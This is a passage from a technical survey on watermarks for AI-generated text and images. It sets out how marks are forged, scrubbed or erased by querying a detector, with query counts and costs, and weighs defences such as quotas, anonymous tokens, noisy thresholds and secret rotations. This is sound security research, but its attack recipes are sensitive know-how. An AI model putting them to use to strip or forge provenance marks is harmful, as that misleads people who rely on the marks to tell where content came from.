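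These watermarks can be forged because they are attached to the starting noise, not to what the picture shows. Someone can copy the hidden pattern from one picture to another without understanding it. Cao and colleagues write that nobody without the key can feasibly forge the pseudorandom-code watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song, but this is true only of creating a mark from scratch, not of copying an existing one.

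Wang and colleagues measured how often detectors accept copied watermarks, and proposed a defence called Tripwire-WM. The pseudorandom code fixes only the sign of each number in the starting noise, so Tripwire-WM uses the sizes to store a description of the picture. It generates a draft picture, reduces its content to 128 bits, and encodes these in the sizes before generating the final picture. A copied watermark carries the description of the picture it came from, so the detector can find that it doesn't match the new picture. An earlier defence, SemBind, ties the signs to the content.

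The table shows the share of forgeries that the detector accepted when the forger used the provider's own image model. The first figure in each cell is for the pseudorandom code and the second is for Gaussian Shading++, which combines such a code with an encrypted message.

| Defence | New pictures | Altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% / 96.9% | 99% / 100% |
| SemBind | 16.9% / 46.2% | 17% / 55% |
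| Tripwire-WM | 1.4% / 1.8% | 0% / 0% |

Tripwire-WM still accepted at least 99% of genuine watermarked pictures. The zeros are less certain than they look because they come from only 100 altered photographs per watermark. On a second set of prompts, less like the captions used to train the defence, the detector accepted 10% to 13% of newly generated forgeries, mostly those whose subject was similar to the original picture's.

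More importantly, the researchers assume that the forger can't query the detector. The network that describes the picture's content has to stay secret, and there is no mathematical proof that it will. A private detection protocol would let every content holder query the detector, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for such a service.

### What a positive answer proves

A positive result from a sound protocol proves that the content scores above the threshold under the key used. If the provider committed to that key in advance, the result also holds for the provider's declared key. For green-list text, the one-in-100,000 false-positive rate then makes chance an unlikely explanation, provided the writer had no access to the key, marked text or the detector's answers.

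A positive detection result doesn't identify who wrote the text. The provider's model may have written all of it, or somebody may have changed a few decisive words afterwards. Somebody else may have marked the text with a leaked key, or built it by querying the detector. Another company's model may also have memorised marked text and repeated it.

Circumstances can rule out some of these explanations. If a document provably existed before the provider opened its detection service, nobody could have used that service to forge it. A company that finds a mark in a routine report by its own staff has little reason to suspect forgery, because the staff had nothing to gain from a positive result. An anonymous marked text containing an accusation against the provider deserves much more suspicion, even if its transcript is flawless. For images, a receipt issued at generation can tie the mark to the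 exact pixels, if the provider is honest and the receipt has survived.

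## Limiting what a detector gives away when it cannot see the queries

The operator of a detection portal that can see the queries can block a user who submits the same essay 300 times with a different word changed each time. A provider that offers private detection can't tell those submissions from 300 unrelated essays, whether it garbles circuits or evaluates blinded numbers.

### Recognising an attack from its queries

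In *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (2017), Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues showed how much an operator can learn from queries it can see. Their "metadetector" leaves the watermark detector unchanged and examines the submitted content for line searches, which nearly all known oracle attacks use. In a line search, the attacker blends a marked picture with an unmarked one, submits the blend, and uses the detector's answer to choose the next blend, getting closer to the detection threshold each time. The blends lie almost on a straight line between the two original pictures, whereas pictures from honest users are unrelated. In a simulation with 20,000 components per picture, three queries were enough to expose the attack almost every time.

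An attacker who knows about the metadetector can hide the blends among ordinary pictures. The researchers estimate that checking every possible subset of a batch of only 50 queries would take about 892 years. Tondi and colleagues instead calculate a single number for the whole batch that drops towards zero if some queries are nearly combinations of others. In a simulation, this exposed three blends among 297 ordinary queries. The method also works if the 297 come from other people using the same detector. Attacks were harder to distinguish from honest traffic when the queries were blocks cut from real photographs. An operator that recognises an attack can ban the user or switch to a more complicated detection rule.

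The metadetector needs to see the submitted content, so it cannot work in this form with private detection. In principle, the circuit could compare the texts instead. After each test, the key owner and the content holder would each keep one share of the text, and the next circuit would recombine the shares and count how many tokens match the new text. For 200 tokens, this takes about 0.3 megabytes per earlier text, so checking against 100 earlier texts would nearly double the 33 megabytes of a garbled green-list test. The shares would need authentication tags, because a dishonest holder could otherwise enter a false history. An attacker could also evade the comparison by inserting one word at the beginning, which shifts every later token out of position, or by opening a new account with no history. Honest people also retest documents after revising them, so a match would not prove an attack.

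### What the service can still observe

Blinding hides only the content of a query. Luan and colleagues note that in VOW, their oblivious protocol, the service may still see the number of evaluations, the user's account, the timing, and where one request ends and the next begins.

These signals are enough to spot a careless forger. An honest test sends all the combinations from a text in one batch, but a forger who picks words by their colours has to wait for each answer before sending the next query. The simplest version of the forgery that Luan and colleagues tested sends the service about 450 requests, each with a single combination. The forger can make these look like ordinary tests by padding every request to 200 combinations, which takes only about six megabytes of traffic in total. The service can still detect that all the requests came from one account within an hour.

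*Puppy* gives up even this signal, because its content holders contact the helper through an anonymous network.

### Quotas, and people with many accounts

A quota limits how many tests each account can run. It works outside the circuit and adds no traffic. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so the quota also limits what one account can learn to one bit per test. The table shows how a quota of 20 tests a day affects the attacks described earlier.

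| Attack using yes-or-no answers | Answers needed | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing a file of computer code | up to about 30 | 2 days | 1 day |
| Forging a text with 300 combinations | at least 450 | 23 days | 1 day |
| Erasing a neural image watermark with small changes | 2,000 in the experiment | 100 days | 1 day |
| Learning the fixed pattern in basic Gaussian Shading | at least 16,384 | over 2 years | 9 days |

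The last column shows the weakness of quotas. What the detector gives away depends on the total number of answers, and people who share their results can each stay within the limit. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, point out that an attacker who can write all the queries in advance can spread them over many accounts and run them in parallel. They expect attacks that depend on earlier answers to be harder to speed up, since each query has to wait for the previous answer. Such an attacker can still get around a quota by switching to a second account when the first reaches its limit.

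Identity checks or fees make extra accounts harder to get. They also exclude some people who need the test, and a fee deters a forger only if it exceeds what the forgery is worth. A provider could admit only courts, newspapers and similar organisations, but the public would still have no detector.

*Puppy* suggests limiting tests per asset instead, with the owner or the helper allowing only a certain number in a given period. This works without accounts, but a rival could use up the allowance and stop honest holders from testing. The limit also doesn't work for AI-generated text found online, which has no asset number to count tests against.

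A query quota does not stop someone who needs only one answer. A student who paraphrases an essay and tests it once to check that the watermark is gone looks the same as an honest user.

### Anonymous single-use tokens

A service can enforce a quota without recording who tests what. Luan and colleagues mention Privacy Pass, a system that issues digital tickets using the same kind of function as VOW. In a version for watermark detection, the user would log in, draw a random serial number and have the service evaluate a keyed function on it in blinded form. Later, the user would connect anonymously and present the serial number with the function's value. The service would recompute the value, check that nobody had used the serial number before, and run one test. Because of the blinding, it couldn't connect the test with the login.

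Issuing and spending a token takes a few hundred bytes at most, which is negligible next to a garbled circuit. The service must also store every used serial number. It needs a separate key for the tokens, because issuing a token under the watermark key would amount to a VOW evaluation that uses up no token. In Puppy, an owner could give each buyer a fixed number of tokens, which would restore a limit per buyer without revealing the buyer's identity to the helper.

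However, anonymity prevents the service from linking tests to accounts. Someone who runs 450 tests within an hour looks the same as 450 people who run one each, so the service has to rely entirely on limiting the number of tokens it issues. Users can also sell or pool their tokens without the service being able to tell.

### Random noise in the threshold

The circuit can also make each answer less informative by adding noise to the number of green tokens before comparing it with the threshold. For example, each party can enter 196 random bits, which the circuit XORs in pairs to produce 196 coin tosses. Neither party can control the tosses as long as the other's bits are random. The circuit adds the number of heads to the green count and raises the threshold by 98, the average number of heads. The noise has a standard deviation of 7 and adds less than 20 kilobytes to the 33 megabytes.

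This protection makes the detector less sensitive. To keep false positives at one in 100,000 for a 200-token text, the threshold has to rise from 131 to about 142, so the test misses more watermarked texts that are short or edited. The answer also becomes partly random, which is awkward in a dispute.

For a text at the threshold, losing one green token now changes the probability of a yes by only 5.7 percentage points. An attacker comparing the two versions of the text needs roughly 1,700 tests of each to determine one token's colour with 95% confidence. Tondi and colleagues object to random thresholds because attackers can average out the randomness this way.

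A cleverer attacker would vary many combinations at once. If the unknown colours in a query contribute as much random variation as the coins do, the attacker learns about 0.28 bits per answer on average, compared with one bit from an ideal query without noise. Learning 450 colours would then take at least about 1,600 answers instead of 450. This is an information limit, not a worked-out attack, but it shows that noise may only multiply the attacker's work by a small factor.

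The circuit could derive the noise from the text with a second secret key, so that the same text always gets the same answer and an attacker can't average out the noise by repeating a query. Running AES over the whole text would add about four megabytes. The attacker could still get fresh noise by changing irrelevant words, which isn't hard. VOW can't use noise of either kind, because its holder sees the colours and does the counting.

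### Answers released in batches

A service could collect queries all day and release the answers in the evening. With garbled circuits, this takes almost no extra work. The key owner sends each circuit immediately but delays sending the decoding table, which the holder needs to interpret the output label. The honest user has to wait as well, which a newspaper close to its deadline may be unable to do.

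The delay slows attackers who need one answer to choose the next query. Luan and colleagues' forger makes at least one round of queries for each selected word, or about 300 rounds for a text with 300 combinations, which takes most of a year if answers are released once a day. The forger can work several words ahead by querying every possible continuation, but the number of queries then grows exponentially.

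Other attacks need very few rounds. To learn a fixed pattern of 16,384 signs, an attacker can use the first batch of queries to find an input that scores exactly at the threshold, then change each sign separately in the second. This takes two evenings if the quota allows that many queries.

### Puppy's cache of earlier answers

*Puppy* describes a cache, meant mainly to avoid repeated work and protect the helper from floods of requests. Before a test, the holder calculates a perceptual hash, a short summary that tends to stay the same for similar content. It also measures how similar the suspect asset is to the one it bought. It sends both results to the helper, which may already have a stored answer. If the mark survived in a copy that is 70% similar to the original, it very likely survived in one that is 80% similar. If the mark did not survive in a copy, it very likely did not survive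 in less similar ones either. The printed protocol has both comparisons backwards, so it would use a positive result for a copy with 90% similarity to answer yes for one with only 70%.

With the comparisons corrected, the cache would also hinder attackers, because near-identical versions would get the same stored answer and the attacker couldn't see where the detector's answer changes. In the paper's experiments, the cache answered about 60 times as many requests as a standard cache did.

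But the holder calculates the hash, so a dishonest holder can get a fresh run of the detector for every query by inventing a new hash. It can also add misleading entries to the cache. The paper proposes a zero-knowledge proof that the hash is correct. Calculating the hash inside the circuit would also work, but the full image would then have to enter the circuit, which takes about 300 megabytes of oblivious transfers for a 512 × 512 pixel image.

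The cache also weakens the holder's privacy because the helper receives the result, the similarity and the hash, and can compare the hash with those of documents it already knows. *Puppy* treats this as harmless, but a company testing a confidential report may disagree. A reader who finds an AI-generated text online also usually has no original to compare it with.

### Codes that withstand an attacker with a detector

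All these measures limit the number of answers or make them less precise. A watermark could instead be designed so that the detector's answers don't help an attacker. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) take this approach with pseudorandom codes, whose codewords look random to anyone without the key.

Earlier proofs of robustness covered only blind errors, meaning those made by someone who hasn't seen any other codewords. The paper uses an example from Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach to show why this isn't enough. In the example, a model watermarks its answers unless the prompt contains the watermark. This exception doesn't make the watermark any easier to remove with blind changes. But an attacker can get an unmarked answer without editing any text, by asking for a marked text and submitting it as the next prompt.

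A code is *adaptively robust* if no efficient attacker can make the decoder fail by changing at most a given share of a codeword's symbols, even after requesting any number of codewords. *Ideal security* also gives the attacker access to the decoder. It requires that the real system be indistinguishable from an imaginary one that returns truly random strings and later recognises only strings close to those. An attacker can predict the imaginary decoder's answers by comparing a query with the strings it has received, so it learns nothing new from the answers. A private detection protocol could then answer any number of queries safely, at least for changes within the limit.

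The remaining definition, *chosen-ciphertext security*, takes its name from encryption, where it means that a message stays secret even from an attacker who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. For codes, the attacker has the decoder and the encoding key. Because the attacker can use that key to create marked content, the guarantee covers removal of the mark but not forgery.

| Guarantee | What the attacker has | Share of symbols it may change | Assumptions |
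|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive robustness, mark only | Encoding key | Anything below ½ | None |
| Adaptive robustness, one-bit message | Encoding key | Anything below ¼ | None |
| Ideal security | Codewords and decoder | Anything below ¼ | Learning parity with noise is very hard |
| Chosen-ciphertext security | Encoding key and decoder | Some fixed share | The same, and a hash that acts as a random function |

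The first two limits are the best possible. An attacker who changes half of the symbols can turn a codeword into pure noise, and one who changes a quarter can construct a string equally close to two codewords with different messages.

The theorems hold for suitably chosen parameters, which aren't always the ones people use. In Gunn and colleagues' image watermark, for example, the default parity checks are short enough for an attacker to find by brute force, without querying the detector.

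The theorems also assume that the attacker only replaces symbols and never inserts or deletes them, so they don't cover a paraphrase that adds and drops words throughout a text. Alrabiah and colleagues note that existing methods handle insertions and deletions by converting them into replacements, so their results may extend to such edits, but they have not investigated this.

### Hiding which signs are easy to flip

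For pictures, counting replacements is a more natural measure, because the recovered starting noise always has the same number of components. But changing the signs of a quarter of those components may not change the picture much. Many of them are close to zero, and the attack in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by flipping the signs of those closest to zero first.

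An attacker who uses random noise to flip a quarter of the signs has to add noise as strong as the starting noise. Flipping the signs of the quarter of values closest to zero takes a change only about 18% as large. Lee and colleagues report savings of up to a factor of 15 in some settings. The altered noise still looks like ordinary random noise, so the picture's quality hardly suffers.

Lee and colleagues defend against this by rotating the starting noise with a secret matrix. In two dimensions, this is like hiding which way is north on a map where a point's north and east coordinates must keep their signs. An attacker who doesn't know the direction can't use a small coordinate on their own map to tell how near the point is to the real dividing lines. With 16,384 dimensions, any change the attacker makes is spread across all the hidden coordinates. Lee and colleagues prove that the attacker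 can then do no better than adding random noise, provided the detector accepts everything close enough to a codeword.

The proof covers an attacker who has many marked pictures but no answers from the detector. Lee and Chang's attack uses the detector's answers to find the hidden axes. It adds random noise to a marked sample many times, submits all the versions at once, and keeps those that the detector rejects. These versions are slightly stretched along the hidden axes, which a standard statistical method can then recover. For the dimensions of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attack used about 268 million queries and took 23 hours on five graphics cards. The axes it found had an average similarity of at least 0.87 to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

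The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of the detector. Against a real service with a quota of 20 tests a day, the attack would need more than 13 million accounts to finish in one day. Without a quota, it would still require transferring about nine petabytes of data, assuming a 34-megabyte garbled circuit for each test, which is the estimate for an image code without the rotation. For now, the amount of traffic alone would protect the matrix from anyone limited to a private service, but not from someone with a copy of the detector.

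### A theorem for one batch of queries

Lee and Chang's paper also presents a watermark that provably withstands this attack. It splits the starting noise into two halves:

1. The software draws a random number r for each picture and encodes it with a pseudorandom code. The codeword sets the signs in the first half.
2. A keyed function of r sets the signs in the second half, which the software then rotates with a one-time matrix derived from r.
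3. It rotates both halves together with a long-term secret matrix and generates the picture.
4. The detector undoes the long-term rotation, decodes r from the first half, rebuilds the one-time matrix, and checks the signs in the second half.

The detector says no if the share of wrong signs exceeds τ₁ in the first half or τ₂ in the second. The theorem requires

τ₁ − τ₂ > √(ln d · ln ln d / d),

where d is the number of components. The second half therefore tolerates fewer errors. Noise that an attacker adds without knowing the matrices affects both halves about equally, so whenever it spoils the first, it has almost certainly spoiled the second already. The answer then depends only on the one-time matrix, which is useless for the next picture, and reveals practically nothing about the long-term one.

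For Stable Diffusion 2.1, d is 16,384 and the required gap is about 0.037. In the version that carries a message, Lee and Chang measured tolerances of 0.31 and 0.26, a gap of 0.05. For the larger model SDXL, the required gap is about 0.020 and the actual gap is 0.03.

In the theorem, the attacker sees marked and unmarked samples, submits one batch of queries, and then receives a new marked sample to alter. If it may shift the starting noise by a distance ε, its chance of removing the mark exceeds that of random noise of size √2·ε by at most a negligible amount. The factor of √2 arises because the attacker may learn which directions belong to which half and concentrate its shift on one half.

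In the experiments, the attack on the long-term matrix failed, with a similarity of at most 0.01. The detector recognised 93% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 after JPEG compression at quality 50. At a distance of 30, flipping the smallest numbers removed the mark from 8% of pictures, the same rate as random noise. On an unprotected code, the same distance would be enough to flip about 29% of the signs, compared with 7% for random noise.

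### What the theorem leaves out

A real content holder can choose new queries based on earlier answers, and Lee and Chang describe how such an attacker would probably break their scheme. The attacker would first recover the rotated axes of the second half for one marked picture, then send only queries that leave this half unchanged. The detector's answers would then depend on the first half, and therefore on the long-term matrix. The attack again needs on the order of d² queries, but only two rounds, so releasing answers once a day would hardly slow it down. Lee and Chang leave a scheme that is secure against this attacker to future work, and for now recommend rate limits, delays and detectors that keep a record of earlier queries. A private service can't use the last of these without an addition like the comparison circuit described above.

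The theorem also measures changes as distances in the starting noise, which is far from how people alter pictures. If another model draws the same scene from scratch, the new picture has unrelated starting noise, at a distance of about 181 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Random noise that strong would also remove the mark, so the theorem gives no guarantee at that distance. A milder form of regeneration adds some noise to the picture's compressed representation and uses a diffusion model to remove it. In Lee and Chang's experiments, the watermark survived this at all three strengths they tried, but their proof does not guarantee that it will.

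Running this detector privately would be very hard. Undoing the long-term rotation takes 268 million multiplications with secret numbers, or about 550 gigabytes in a garbled circuit if each number has eight bits. Oblivious transfer could reduce this to around six gigabytes. But the one-time matrix depends on r, which the detector recovers only halfway through, and building a random rotation in 8,192 dimensions inside the circuit is infeasible. The key owner could build it outside the circuit if it learned r, but r is different for every picture, so a provider that kept records would then know which picture the holder was testing.
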